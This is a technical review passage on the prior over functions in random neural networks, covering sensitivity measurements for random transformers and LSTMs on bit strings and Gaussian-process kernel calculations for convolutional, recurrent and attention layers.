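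If every 20-bit function were equally likely, nearly all networks would have a sensitivity within 0.001 of 0.5. A distribution centred visibly below 0.5 is therefore evidence of a bias.

### Wide weights and ordinary weights

With large weights, drawn either uniformly between −10 and 10 or from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10, most transformers had very low sensitivity, while LSTMs had much higher sensitivity. With either version of Xavier initialization, both architectures had low sensitivity, and that of transformers was only somewhat lower.

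Even the LSTMs with large weights were less sensitive than uniformly chosen functions, so both architectures are biased towards low sensitivity. Transformers are much more biased than LSTMs across weight space as a whole, which the wide schemes sample broadly, and somewhat more biased near the weights from which training normally starts.

The LSTM's equations suggest why its sensitivity depends so much on the size of the weights. With Xavier weights and zero biases, the gates that scale down the old memory are around one half. Each bit's trace then roughly halves at every later step, so only the last several bits can have much effect on the output. Large weights push the gates close to 0 or 1, so the network can keep a stored value over many steps or change it completely. Bhattamishra and colleagues did not test this explanation.

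### Depth, width and length

Bhattamishra and colleagues also varied the networks' shape under the uniform scheme. More layers made high sensitivity more likely in both architectures. But the sensitivities of 12-layer transformers were still heavily concentrated at low values compared with those of one-layer LSTMs, so a difference in depth can't explain the gap.

The sensitivity of transformers fell as the networks became wider and as the strings became longer. Neither change made much difference in LSTMs, whose sensitivity remained quite high even at 200 bits.

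Normalized sensitivity can fall as strings get longer even when the rule stays the same. FIRST always depends on one bit, but its normalized sensitivity falls from 0.2 at five bits to 0.005 at 200. Majority's falls from 0.375 to about 0.06 over the same lengths. So when normalized sensitivity declines with length, the average number of bits whose flip changes the output may still be growing, but more slowly than the string.

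An LSTM that responded only to the last ten bits could have a sensitivity of 0.5 at 20 bits, but at most 0.05 at 200. The measured sensitivity hardly fell with length, so random LSTMs with large weights must often respond to bits far from the end of the string.

### How far hard attention explains the results

Bhattamishra and colleagues tentatively attribute the low sensitivity of random transformers to the nearly hard attention described in the previous section.

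A simple case shows how it could. Suppose one attention step at the classification symbol reads whichever position has the highest score. Flipping a bit matters if the step is reading that bit, or if the flip gives that position the highest score. In a random string of n bits, about two bits on average meet one of these conditions, so the share of bits that matter is about 2/n, which falls with length. More layers give a flipped bit more routes to the output, so sensitivity should rise with depth, as it did in the experiments.

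The formal version of the argument relies on hard-attention transformers being limited to the circuit class AC0. The average sensitivity of functions in this class, counted in bits, grows no faster than a power of log n. This bound is strong for very long strings but weak at 20 bits, where the square of log2 n is already about 19.

Whether attention is hard depends on how widely the scores vary. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) analyses this for random weights, using a model from statistical physics with the same mathematical form as softmax. For T positions with roughly independent scores, attention becomes hard when the standard deviation of the scores reaches √(2 ln T).

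If the scores are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the sum of their exponentials is typically about T·exp(σ²/2), and the largest term is about exp(σ√(2 ln T)). The threshold is σ = √(2 ln T), where both are about T². Below the threshold many positions contribute to the sum, and above it a few positions account for most of the sum.

The threshold is about 2.5 for 20 bits plus a classification symbol, and about 3.0 for 100 bits plus an extra symbol. After layer normalization and the usual division of scores by the square root of the vector length, the standard deviation of the scores equals the layer's width times the variance of a single weight. The table applies this formula to the weight schemes used by Bhattamishra and colleagues and in more recent experiments by Kövér and colleagues.

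| Weight scheme, at width 256 | Standard deviation of a weight | Standard deviation of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, Bhattamishra and colleagues | 10 | 25,600 |
| Uniform from −10 to 10, Bhattamishra and colleagues | 5.8 | about 8,500 |
| Gaussian, Kövér and colleagues | 1 | 256 |
| Uniform from −1 to 1, Kövér and colleagues | 0.58 | about 85 |
| Xavier normal, both studies | 0.0625 | 1 |

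The wide schemes are far above the threshold, which agrees with the nearly hard attention that Bhattamishra and colleagues saw. Xavier normal is below it. The theory is exact only for infinitely long strings and infinitely wide networks, and Giorlandino and Goldt expect a gradual change at finite length, beginning at about half the threshold. A standard deviation of 1 is below even that, and with 21 positions it gives attention about as concentrated as an equal split among eight to ten of them. In *Mind the Gap*, Naderi, Nait Saada and Tanner (2024) also find that Xavier initialization gives soft attention, which in their analysis approaches a uniform average as the network becomes wider.

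Hard attention can therefore explain the results for large weights, but not the low sensitivity of transformers with Xavier weights. It also doesn't easily explain the effect of width. Under the uniform scheme, the scores have a standard deviation of about 270 even at width 8, so attention is already nearly hard in the narrowest networks. Widening them can't make attention much harder, yet sensitivity kept falling as width increased.

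The circuit argument doesn't apply to soft attention either, because realistic models of soft attention can represent parity at every length, as Hahn and Rofin (2024) point out in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*. They instead base their argument on the averaging in soft attention. In a transformer with fixed weights and no layer normalization, flipping one bit changes the vector at any other position by an amount of order 1/n. Layer normalization can magnify these changes.

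#### Typical flips and chosen changes

One theoretical result seems to contradict this. In *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers*, Bombari and Mondelli (2024) proved that a single random attention layer is highly sensitive to changes in one word, however long the text, if the layer is wide enough. For random fully connected layers, the effect of changing one word falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of words. The attention scores have a standard deviation of 1, as under Xavier initialization, so the difference isn't due to larger weights.

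Bombari and Mondelli measured a different quantity from average sensitivity, namely the largest relative change in an attention layer's output that any allowed change to one word's vector can produce. In their proof, they choose the new vector so that many other positions move nearly all their attention to it. A bit flip only exchanges one fixed vector for another, and average sensitivity is an average over all strings and positions. An attention layer can therefore respond strongly to a specially chosen change in one position even when the typical bit flip has little effect.

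### Sensitivity profiles at 100 bits

Kövér and colleagues measured how sensitivity varies from string to string within random transformers. They used 100-bit strings and initialized the weights in four ways: uniform between −1 and 1, Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the two versions of Xavier initialization. For each initialization, they drew ten sets of 10,000 strings and tested 50 new transformers on each set. The networks had two to six layers and widths from 16 to 1,024.

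Under all four schemes, the vast majority of strings had a sensitivity of 0 bits or close to it. The networks' average sensitivities also clustered near zero, with some higher outliers. In a uniformly random function of 100 bits, by contrast, nearly every string would have a sensitivity between 35 and 65.

Of these four schemes, the uniform and Gaussian weights produce hard attention. Even at the smallest width, their scores have standard deviations of about 5 and 16, above the threshold of 3.0. The Xavier weights produce soft attention. Random transformers therefore have low sensitivity whether their attention is hard or soft, which is stronger evidence for a general bias than the results from very large weights alone. The experiment included no LSTMs, so it doesn't show how the gap between the architectures changes at these weight scales.

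"At or near 0" also covers functions that differ in important ways:

| Function of 100 bits | Share of strings with sensitivity 0 | Sensitivity of the other strings, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | none |
| FIRST | 0% | 1 |
| Parity of three chosen bits | 0% | 3 |
| Majority | 84% | 50 or 51 |

On a scale from 0 to 100, the sensitivity profiles of the constant function, FIRST and three-bit parity all look close to zero, but the difference between zero and nearly zero matters here. Kövér and colleagues prove that, on long enough inputs, random transformers almost surely have some strings with sensitivity exactly 0. This rules out FIRST and sparse parities, which have no such strings. From their measurements, they suggest that the number of these strings grows exponentially with length, faster than the theorem guarantees. A constant function, which computes nothing of interest,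 would also show this growth.

### Near-constant outputs

A network that returns 0 on almost every string trivially has low sensitivity. By the limit given earlier, a function that returns 1 on only 1 percent of strings has a sensitivity of at most 0.02, no matter which strings they are. That is lower than the sensitivity of FIRST, which is 0.05 at 20 bits.

Averaging makes such lopsided functions likely. Suppose a network averages its bits, counting a one as +1 and a zero as −1, then adds a constant and returns 1 if the result is positive. Biases, position vectors and the classification symbol's vector could contribute to the constant. If the constant is 0, the network computes majority. If it is 0.5, the network returns 1 when more than a quarter of the bits are ones. It then returns 0 on about 2 percent of 20-bit strings but only about 3 in 10 million 100-bit strings, so it would almost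 certainly look constant in a sample of 10,000 100-bit strings.

#### Evidence from decoder-only transformers

In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in untrained decoder-only transformers, where each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. They gave the models random sequences of tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000 and recorded which next token each model considered most likely. In a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion weights, a single token was the top prediction for 5.2 percent of sequences of length 64 and 10.2 percent of sequences of length 1,024. If all tokens were equally likely to be the top prediction, each would be expected to rank first for about 0.002 percent of sequences.

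This happened because the final vectors for unrelated inputs pointed partly in the same direction. Their average cosine similarity (0 for unrelated directions, 1 for identical ones) was 0.46 in a 12-layer model. It was 0.25 with the attention layers removed and close to 0 with only attention layers.

Li and colleagues trace this to units such as ReLU, which treat positive and negative values differently. Because ReLU's outputs are never negative, different inputs produce hidden vectors with a shared component. In a simplified network without residual connections or normalization, one ReLU layer raises the expected similarity of unrelated inputs from 0 to 1/π, or about 0.32. Averaging over T positions preserves the shared component while the differences largely cancel, which raises the similarity to T/(T + π − 1), or 0.98 for 128 positions. With tanh, which treats positive and negative values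 symmetrically, the expected similarity stays at 0.

A network can compute one output bit by taking the sign of a weighted sum of the final vector's entries. If the weights are random Gaussians and there is no bias, two inputs whose final vectors have cosine similarity c get different outputs with probability arccos(c)/π. This probability is 50 percent for unrelated vectors, about 35 percent at a similarity of 0.46 and 6 percent at 0.98. Bit strings may produce even more similar vectors than random sequences of tokens, since two random strings have the same bit at about half of their positions.

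The effect is weaker in some transformers. In a small model with the design of LLaMA-2, a family of language models from Meta, the most common token came first for only 0.06 to 0.09 percent of sequences. LLaMA-2 multiplies the output of each nonlinear unit by a second value that can be positive or negative, which probably cancels much of the shared component. The choice of unit may therefore strongly affect how often a random transformer's output is nearly constant. Li and colleagues did not measure sensitivity to bit flips, so their experiments identify a possible cause of the Boolean results but don't show how much of those results it explains.

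#### Correcting for the balance of 0s and 1s

Neither study of random Boolean functions controls for this effect. For seven-bit networks, Bhattamishra and colleagues computed both sensitivity and entropy, which depends only on the share of ones, but they did not compare the sensitivities of LSTMs and transformers with the same share of ones. Kövér and colleagues describe no such comparison at 100 bits. A literature search found no other study that compares random LSTMs or transformers in this way.

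A simple correction is to divide the average sensitivity, counted in bits, by 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of ones. The result is the average number of bits in the non-constant parities of the function's Fourier expansion, weighted by their squared coefficients. It is always between 1 and n.

The correction can reverse the ranking of two functions. At 20 bits, the function that returns 1 when more than a quarter of the bits are ones has an average sensitivity of 0.44 bits, less than half that of FIRST. It therefore appears simpler than FIRST, even though it depends on all 20 bits and FIRST depends on only one. After the correction, it scores about 5.5, while FIRST still scores 1.

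Applying this to the existing experiments would require no new networks, since estimating sensitivity already requires the output on each sampled string. Networks that give the same output on every sampled string would have to be counted separately, because their estimated p is 0 or 1 and the ratio is undefined. The comparison would show whether random transformers compute simpler rules than random LSTMs or mainly give the same output more often.

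### Architectures without measurements

Bhattamishra and colleagues also list gated recurrent units (GRUs) and simple recurrent networks with tanh units in their setup, but they show no separate sensitivity results for random networks of either kind. GRUs use fewer gates than an LSTM and have no separate memory vector. The search also found no measurements of Boolean sensitivity from 2025 or 2026 for random GRUs, decoder-only transformers or state-space models (recurrent networks whose memory changes by a mostly linear rule).

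Decoder-only transformers may give results similar to those for encoders, because the last position can attend to the whole string. Giorlandino and Goldt find that their theory approximately describes late positions in such models, but not early ones. State-space models are harder to predict from the LSTM results, because how long they retain a bit depends on how their memory is initialized. Some are designed to start with long memories, while an LSTM with Xavier weights and zero biases tends to forget quickly.

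## Kernel calculations for convolutional networks with and without pooling

Most of what researchers know about the prior of convolutional networks comes from calculation. When a network is very wide, its random outputs follow a Gaussian distribution whose details depend on the network's architecture. This method works for inputs of any size, including photographs, for which counting how often each function recurs is infeasible.

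### The Gaussian-process limit

A network's output is a weighted sum over the units of its last hidden layer. If the weights are random and independent and the layer is wide, the central limit theorem makes the outputs on any finite set of inputs approximately jointly Gaussian. In the limit of infinite width they are exactly jointly Gaussian, which means the random network is a Gaussian process. If the weights have mean zero, the kernel k(x, x′), which is the covariance between the outputs on inputs x and x′, determines this process completely.

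For a convolutional network, width means the number of filters in a layer, also known as channels. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*, proved that the limit exists with and without pooling as the channels in all hidden layers grow in number together. One calculates the kernel layer by layer. A convolution averages the covariances over the positions that a filter covers, multiplies by the weight variance and adds the bias variance. The nonlinearity then applies a fixed formula. Suppose the sums entering a ReLU on two inputs have equal variance and correlation c. The average product of its two outputs, as a fraction of the largest possible value, is

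R(c) = [√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)] / π

which rises from 0 at c = −1 to 1 at c = 1.

The probability of a labelling is then the probability that m jointly Gaussian numbers, one for each input, have the required signs. For two inputs, this is given by the arccosine formula of the previous section. For hundreds of inputs there is no closed form, so Valle Pérez and colleagues approximated the probability with expectation propagation. This method replaces each sign condition with a Gaussian factor, which makes the product of the factors easy to integrate. It adjusts the factors one at a time until each reproduces the mean and variance that the exact condition would give.

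They checked the limit on ten MNIST images of handwritten digits, for which only 1,024 labellings are possible. Labels from 10^7 random fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 784 units had almost the same frequencies as labels from the Gaussian process. Expectation propagation is less exact and appeared to overestimate probabilities. On 1,000 inputs, its log-probabilities differed by up to about 10 percent from those of a second approximation. For a probability of e^−500, a 10 percent difference in the log-probability changes the probability by a factor of e^50, or about 5 × 10^21.

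*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) avoids the infinite-width assumption by studying small convolutional networks with max-pooling, whose roughly 76,000 to 152,000 weights are all +1 or −1. It uses the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics, which flips a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm favours moves towards rare combinations until it visits all combinations about equally often, so it can measure regions of weight space far too small for direct sampling to hit. The paper sorts networks by accuracy on images. Sorting networks with seven-bit inputs by how many truth-table entries agree with parity could give an estimate of parity's prior probability, which direct sampling could not provide for transformers.

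### Labellings of photographs

The estimate for convolutional networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, described earlier, uses the Gaussian-process method. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew the weights 250 times and calculated the probability of each resulting labelling. This probability fell as the critical sample ratio rose. For pictures, the ratio is the share of sampled pictures for which some input within a fixed distance gets a different label.

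The 250 labellings came from the prior itself, so the plot compares only typical labellings and leaves out any too rare to turn up in 250 draws. A bias on photographs also might not carry over to Boolean functions. A network could favour smooth labellings of photographs and still have no preference between, say, majority and a scrambled function with equally many ones.

The same method gives the probability of the correct labels, and from that a bound on the error of a network that fits them. The bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of learning theory that starts from a prior over functions:

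−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

Here m is the number of training examples, and P(U) is the probability that a random network labels them all correctly. ε is the expected error on new data of a function drawn from the prior, restricted to functions that fit the examples. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set. Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated the bound for 10,000 examples from three datasets, each divided into two classes, and compared it with the error of trained networks. One of the datasets, Fashion-MNIST, consists of pictures of clothing.

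| Data | Convolutional: error | Convolutional: bound | Fully connected: error | Fully connected: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.023 | 0.134 | 0.031 | 0.169 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.071 | 0.175 | 0.070 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.320 | 0.485 | 0.341 | 0.518 |

The convolutional network's bound is lower than the fully connected network's on all three datasets, and its error is lower on two. Solving the formula for P(U) gives a probability of about 10^−620 that a random convolutional network produces the correct MNIST labels, and about 10^−800 that a random fully connected network does. A uniform choice among labellings would produce them with probability 10^−3,010. On CIFAR-10, the probabilities are about 10^−2,880 for convolutional networks and 10^−3,160 for fully connected networks, so a random fully connected network is less likely to produce the correct labels than a uniform choice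 is.

The CIFAR-10 comparison is fragile. A 10 percent error in the log-probability would be as large as the gap between the two architectures, so the ranking depends on the approximation erring by similar amounts for both. The networks also differed in depth and initialization. The convolutional network had four layers and a standard deviation parameter of 1 for its weights and biases, while the fully connected one had a single hidden layer and a parameter of 10. In later work, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* reports that this type of bound captures the effect of architecture remarkably well, but *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) finds that the best PAC-Bayes bounds for deep networks have only limited connections to P(U) or to performance on new data.

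The same experiments provide stronger evidence when the architecture is held fixed. As the researchers replaced more of the correct labels with random ones, the probability of the labels fell by many orders of magnitude for both the convolutional and the fully connected network.

### Why shared weights need pooling

Novak and colleagues proved that, without pooling, sharing filters across positions makes no difference to a convolutional network's prior in the limit of infinitely many channels. In that limit, the network has exactly the same kernel as a locally connected network, which has the same connections but separate filters for each position.

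The reason is that, without pooling, the last layer gives each position its own independent weights. Contributions from different positions are therefore uncorrelated, whatever the filters are. Inside the network, the covariance between two inputs has an entry for every pair of positions, such as position 2 on one input with position 5 on the other. The output's kernel averages only the entries that pair a position with itself. Sharing filters changes only the other entries, so it does not affect the output's kernel.

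With average pooling, all positions share one readout weight per channel. The kernel then averages over all pairs of positions, including the entries that depend on convolutional weight sharing. Pooling and weight sharing are both needed to change more than the kernel's scale, since pooling a locally connected network only rescales its kernel.

Convolution and pooling each improve the predictions of infinite-width priors on images. Novak and colleagues conditioned the Gaussian processes on CIFAR-10's training images, using all ten classes. Test error was 41.1 percent with the fully connected prior, 32.9 percent with the convolutional prior without pooling, and 22.6 percent with pooling added. These predictions did not involve training any network by gradient descent, so the improvement comes from the priors.

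At finite width, weight sharing can affect the prior even without pooling. For example, a convolutional network with a single filter must detect the same pattern at every position, while a locally connected network can detect a different one at each position.

On a ring, where the last bit is next to the first, rotating both inputs by the same amount leaves the kernel unchanged even without pooling. The prior is therefore symmetric, meaning that a function has the same probability as its rotated copies, so all dictator functions are equally likely. Pooling imposes the much stronger condition that each function is itself symmetric, so rotating the string never changes the function's output.

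### One convolutional layer on bit strings

For bit strings, the kernel has an exact Fourier description. Misiakiewicz and Mei (2022), in *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods*, worked it out for a single convolutional layer on a ring of n bits, with filters that cover windows of q consecutive bits and a linear readout. If x_(k) is the window of x that starts at position k, the kernel without pooling is

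K(x, y) = (1/n) × sum over k of h(⟨x_(k), y_(k)⟩ / q)

The angle brackets denote the dot product of the two windows, with bits written as +1 and −1, so the kernel depends only on how many bits agree in each window. The function h depends on the nonlinearity and the weight distribution.

Misiakiewicz and Mei study the neural tangent kernel, which describes the training of very wide networks. For one layer, this kernel is the sum of two parts, and the part from the readout weights is the kernel of the random network. Both parts have the form above, so the Fourier analysis also applies to the prior, with different values of h.

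The eigenfunctions of this kernel are the parities of sets of bits that fit into one window. The random network's output before the threshold is therefore a sum of these parities, with independent Gaussian coefficients. The coefficient of the parity over a non-empty set S has variance

λ(S) = r(S) × ξ(|S|) / n

where r(S) is the number of windows that contain all of S. The factor ξ depends only on the size of the set and on h. For the constant term the variance is ξ(0). The formula assumes that q is at most n/2, and at most n × 2^(q−1) + 1 parities have a variance above zero.

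Smaller windows leave fewer parities, so the filter size controls how strongly the prior favours local functions. On a ring of seven bits, windows of one, two and three bits leave 8, 15 and 29 of the 128 parities. *Strong inductive biases provably prevent harmless interpolation* (Aerni, Milanta and colleagues, 2023) varies the filter size to change the strength of the bias in the same kernel.

### Seven bits on a ring

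The table covers seven-bit inputs and windows of three bits, for a ReLU layer whose bias contributes as much variance as its weights. The output has no bias. The last two columns give each group's share of the output's variance, averaged over all inputs.

| Parities | Number | Windows containing each | Share without pooling | Share with global average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 7 | 62.5% | 92.1% |
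| Single bits | 7 | 3 | 33.9% | 7.1% |
| Pairs of neighbours | 7 | 2 | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Pairs two apart | 7 | 1 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Three bits in a row | 7 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| All others | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 29 of the 128 parities receive any weight, or 22 if the convolution has no bias terms. A ReLU's output is half its input plus half the input's absolute value. Without bias terms, the absolute value stays the same when every bit in a window flips, so it contributes no three-bit parities.

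Convolution moves weight from interactions between distant bits to interactions between close ones. In a fully connected network with one very wide hidden layer and the same weight distribution, the coefficient for each of the 21 pairs of bits has variance 0.0020. In the convolutional network, the variance is 0.0032 for neighbours, 0.0016 for bits two apart and 0 for bits three apart.

#### Why one layer cannot compute parity

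The parity of all seven bits is among the 99 that get no weight. In the fully connected network, its share is about 0.001 percent. The threshold at the end can't turn a sum of local terms into parity.

Let g(x) be the output before the threshold and P(x) the parity of all seven bits, written as ±1. If the network computed parity, g and P would have the same sign on every input, except that g could be zero on inputs of one parity. The average of g(x)P(x) over all inputs would then be positive. But g is a sum of parities of bits within windows of three, and the average product of two different parities is zero. The average of g(x)P(x) is therefore zero, so the network cannot compute parity.

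The argument holds for any width, nonlinearity and choice of weights, so training can't make one such layer compute parity either. By the same argument, the layer can't compute the exclusive or of two bits three positions apart, although that function is 2-sparse and has an average sensitivity of only 2.

A single convolutional layer takes a weighted vote among windows. Locality restricts the sum before the threshold, but the final function can still depend on all seven bits. Majority and AND both do, and the layer can compute them. Majority needs only equal weights on the seven single bits, and AND needs those plus a constant. A standard bound on how many ways a sum of 29 terms can split 128 points by sign shows that the layer can compute at most about 2^95 of the 2^128 functions.

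#### Sensitivity

The kernel also gives the expected sensitivity. Flipping one bit changes three of the seven windows. In each of these, the ReLU's input after the flip has a correlation of 2/3 with its input before, and R(2/3) is 0.725. The outputs before and after the flip therefore have a correlation of (4 + 3 × 0.725)/7 = 0.882, and their signs differ with probability arccos(0.882)/π, or 0.156.

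For the fully connected network, the figure is 0.162. At 100 bits, again with windows of three, the two figures are 0.041 and 0.044, or about four bits each. Average sensitivity barely differs between the two priors, even though one of them excludes most parities, so experiments that measure only sensitivity would miss most of the effect of convolution.

### What pooling changes on the ring

Local average pooling replaces each filter's value at a position with the average over ω neighbouring positions. Misiakiewicz and Mei show that pooling keeps the same families of parities but correlates the coefficients within each family. For the seven single bits, the coefficients are independent without pooling. With pooling over three positions, the correlation is 2/3 between neighbouring bits, 1/3 between bits two apart, and 0 between bits three apart. With pooling over all seven positions, the coefficients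 are identical.

The seven coefficients around the ring can be split into a constant component, in which all seven are equal, and waves of three frequencies. Pooling over three positions multiplies the variance of the constant component by 3, that of the slowest wave by 1.68, and those of the two faster waves by 0.10 and 0.21. Because none of these factors is zero, every function that was possible without pooling on this ring is still possible with it, but functions that change little under small shifts become more likely.

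Global pooling multiplies the equal component by 7 and removes the others. This reduces the 29 free coefficients to five: one for the constant and one each for the sum of the single bits, the sum over neighbouring pairs, the sum over pairs two apart and the sum over triples. The pooled network can still compute majority, which depends only on the sum of the single bits, but it cannot compute FIRST.

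Two strings are in the same class if one is a rotation of the other. This divides the 128 strings into 20 classes, two with a single constant string and 18 with seven strings each. A network of any depth with circular padding, filters that move one position at a time and global pooling gives the same output for every string in a class, so it can compute at most 2^20 of the 2^128 possible functions.

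A single layer with windows of three can compute far fewer functions. It can't distinguish 0001011 from its mirror image 0001101, because both contain the same seven windows. Nor can it distinguish the complements of these two strings. That leaves 18 distinguishable groups of strings, which a sum of five terms can split in at most 6,428 ways. One can sample this prior without networks by drawing five Gaussian numbers with the variances from the kernel and recording the signs of the 18 sums. A computer could therefore estimate the probability of nearly every function and plot it against complexity.

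Global average pooling also makes constant functions much more common. Averaging over positions leaves the constant term unchanged but reduces the variance of the rest by a factor of seven. With only the constant and single-bit terms, which carry most of the variance, a random network computes a constant function about 15 percent of the time without pooling and about 60 percent with it. Expected sensitivity falls from 0.156 to about 0.07, and much of that drop comes from near-constant outputs. An output bias, or filters with larger biases, would make constant functions even more common.

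Downsampling keeps only every Δ-th pooled value. Misiakiewicz and Mei find that the slowly varying components stay almost the same when Δ ≤ ω, and they prove that the rotation-invariant component is unchanged when Δ = ω. Downsampling without enough pooling discards information. On a ring of eight bits with windows of three and no pooling, keeping every fourth position leaves two windows that cover only six bits, so the other two bits have no effect on the output.

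#### Which targets the priors favour

Misiakiewicz and Mei tested these preferences with kernel regression, which predicts new values by conditioning a Gaussian process on examples. They used 30-bit strings, windows of 10 bits and local pooling over 5 positions. One target was the sum of the products of every three neighbouring bits around the ring. The other was the same sum with alternating signs, so shifting the string by one position reverses the sign of the sum.

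For the first target, theory predicts that learning requires on the order of 27,000 examples with the fully connected kernel, 3,000 with convolution alone, 600 with local pooling and 100 with global pooling. The test errors followed the same ranking. For the second target, convolution alone did as well as before, local pooling did worse, and global pooling did no better than always predicting zero.

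Relative to a fully connected network, convolution raises the probability of functions that combine information from short windows. Average pooling adds a preference for functions that depend on how often each pattern occurs and little on where. These results show which functions gain or lose weight before the threshold, but not that P(f) falls exponentially with LZ complexity. Locality also differs from having a short description. Parity of all seven bits is easy to describe but gets no weight, and a sum with 29 arbitrary coefficients can give a function with no short description.

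### Depth, padding and max-pooling

Adding convolutional layers weakens the restriction to short windows. With three-bit filters, a unit in the second layer depends on five bits and a unit in the third on seven. The argument against parity still applies to two layers, because the output is a sum of functions of five bits each, but it doesn't apply to three. Global pooling doesn't exclude parity from the three-layer network either, because parity doesn't change under rotation. A hidden fully connected layer between the convolution and the output would also remove the restriction.

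Misiakiewicz and Mei sketch how a second layer adds products of parities from two windows within a certain distance of each other. Pooling after the first layer makes the result depend less on the distance between the two windows, while pooling after the second makes it depend less on where the pair occurs in the string.

Very deep networks lose this structure because, as Novak and colleagues note, the kernel approaches a fixed point with increasing depth where all pairs of different inputs have the same correlation. Nearly all random networks compute constant functions if that correlation is close to 1, while all functions become equally likely if it is 0, as in the chaotic tanh networks described earlier. The kernel approaches its fixed point much more slowly at a critical setting of the weight and bias variances between these extremes.

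Calculating a deep kernel with pooling requires over a million covariance entries for every pair of 32 by 32 pixel images, so Novak and colleagues estimate such kernels by averaging over random finite networks. Seven-bit inputs require only 49 entries per pair, or about 800,000 across all pairs, so the exact kernel is easy to calculate at any depth.

**Zero padding** breaks the symmetry of the ring because it surrounds the string with zeros instead of joining its ends. Novak and colleagues accordingly describe pooled networks as invariant to shifts only up to edge effects. These edge effects let a single layer with global average pooling compute FIRST, which it cannot do on a ring. Suppose one filter computes x_k − x_(k+1) at each position k and a second computes the negative. Subtracting the second filter's ReLU output from the first's recovers x_k − x_(k+1). Around a ring, these differences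 add up to zero. With zero padding, their sum over the seven positions is x_1, because the value beyond the end is zero. The limit of 2^20 functions therefore no longer holds.

A random network is unlikely to produce such an exact cancellation. With one layer of three-bit filters, the padding directly affects only the two end positions, so the prior should stay close to the invariant one on long strings. Each further layer extends the padding's influence one position inward, so on seven-bit strings it reaches the middle after four layers.

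Global **max-pooling** keeps the limit of 2^20 functions on a ring but favours different functions within it. Misiakiewicz and Mei leave max-pooling to future work, and their formulas don't carry over because taking a maximum is not linear. In a single layer, the maximum of a filter's values depends only on which windows occur, whereas the average also depends on how often each one occurs.

The strings 1110000 and 1111000 contain the same six kinds of window, so one layer with windows of three and global max-pooling gives them the same output. This network therefore cannot compute majority, although it could with average pooling. It can't compute parity either, since 0000001 and 0001001 also contain the same kinds of window. It can still compute functions such as "111 occurs somewhere in the string". With many channels, its output is still a sum of many independent terms, so the Gaussian-process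 limit applies. One could estimate the kernel by the same averaging over random networks.

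## Kernel calculations for recurrent networks and transformers

Wide recurrent networks and transformers can also be Gaussian processes, but the usual proof fails for both. It assumes that each layer's weights are independent of the layer's input. A recurrent network multiplies by the same matrix at every step, so its later inputs depend on that matrix. Attention has a different problem, because it computes its scores by multiplying random vectors by each other.

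### Recurrent networks in the wide limit

*Tensor Programs I* (Yang, 2019) solved the problem of reused weights for nearly every standard architecture, including simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs. The proof breaks a network into steps that either multiply a vector by a random matrix or apply a function to every entry. As the vectors get longer, the products behave like jointly Gaussian numbers. Products with different matrices are uncorrelated, while Wh and Wh′, which share a matrix, have a covariance proportional to the average product of the corresponding entries of h and h′.

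For a simple recurrent network that reads two bit strings x and y, this gives a recursion for the covariance C_t between the sums entering the nonlinearity φ at step t:

C_t = σ_w² × E[φ(u)φ(v)] + σ_x² m_t + σ_b²

Here u and v are Gaussian random variables with the variances and covariance of the previous step, and m_t is 1 if the strings have the same bit at step t and 0 otherwise. The three σ² terms are the variances for the recurrent weights, the input weights and the biases. The last bit enters C_t directly, while earlier bits pass through the average over φ at every later step.

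Yang checked the theory by running 100,000 random networks, each with 1,000 units, on a seven-word sentence and a nine-word sentence. The joint distribution of the two final outputs closely fitted the predicted Gaussian. For simple recurrent networks, GRUs and transformers with widths from 32 to 8,192, the gap between the measured kernel and its limit shrank as one over the square root of the width. Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026), in *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs*, have since proved error bounds of this order for networks with recurrent weight sharing and for a restricted form of attention. The bounds contain an unspecified constant that depends on the network's structure, so we can't use them to calculate how wide a network must be for the limit to be accurate on 20-bit strings.

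The recursion compares the two strings only at the same step. A network with independently drawn weights at each step would follow the same recursion, so for strings of equal length, sharing weights over time doesn't change the prior of a wide simple recurrent network. Weight sharing also didn't change the prior of convolutional networks without pooling.

This limits the automaton explanation of parity, which relies on repeating one rule. With tanh units, the recursion also gives a positive covariance to any two strings that differ in one bit, so their outputs agree more often than not, whereas parity on five bits needs opposite outputs for all 80 such pairs. The LSTMs that computed parity once in 30,000 draws had a hidden size of only 8, and nothing in the wide-limit calculation suggests such a high rate. LSTMs may still differ from simple recurrent networks, because their memory combines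 gate values from many steps and shared weights make those values correlated.

### What the limit does to attention

The number of attention scores for a string of n bits doesn't depend on the network's width, so the randomness in these scores doesn't average out as the width grows. All entries of a head's output share the same random attention weights. In *Infinite attention*, Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) found that the output of a single head was clearly non-Gaussian even at width 1,000. They proved that the output becomes Gaussian if the number of heads also goes to infinity.

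Yang's transformer kernel divides each attention score by the width d, rather than by √d as real transformers do. Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025), in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, kept the √d scaling and a finite number of heads. They proved that the output is then Gaussian only when the scores are held fixed, so its overall distribution is a mixture of Gaussians.

| Limit | Attention weights | Output |
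|---|---|---|
| Yang: scores divided by d | equal for all positions | Gaussian |
| Hron and colleagues: scores divided by √d, infinitely many heads | random, averaged over heads | Gaussian |
| Sakai and colleagues: scores divided by √d, finitely many heads | random | mixture of Gaussians |

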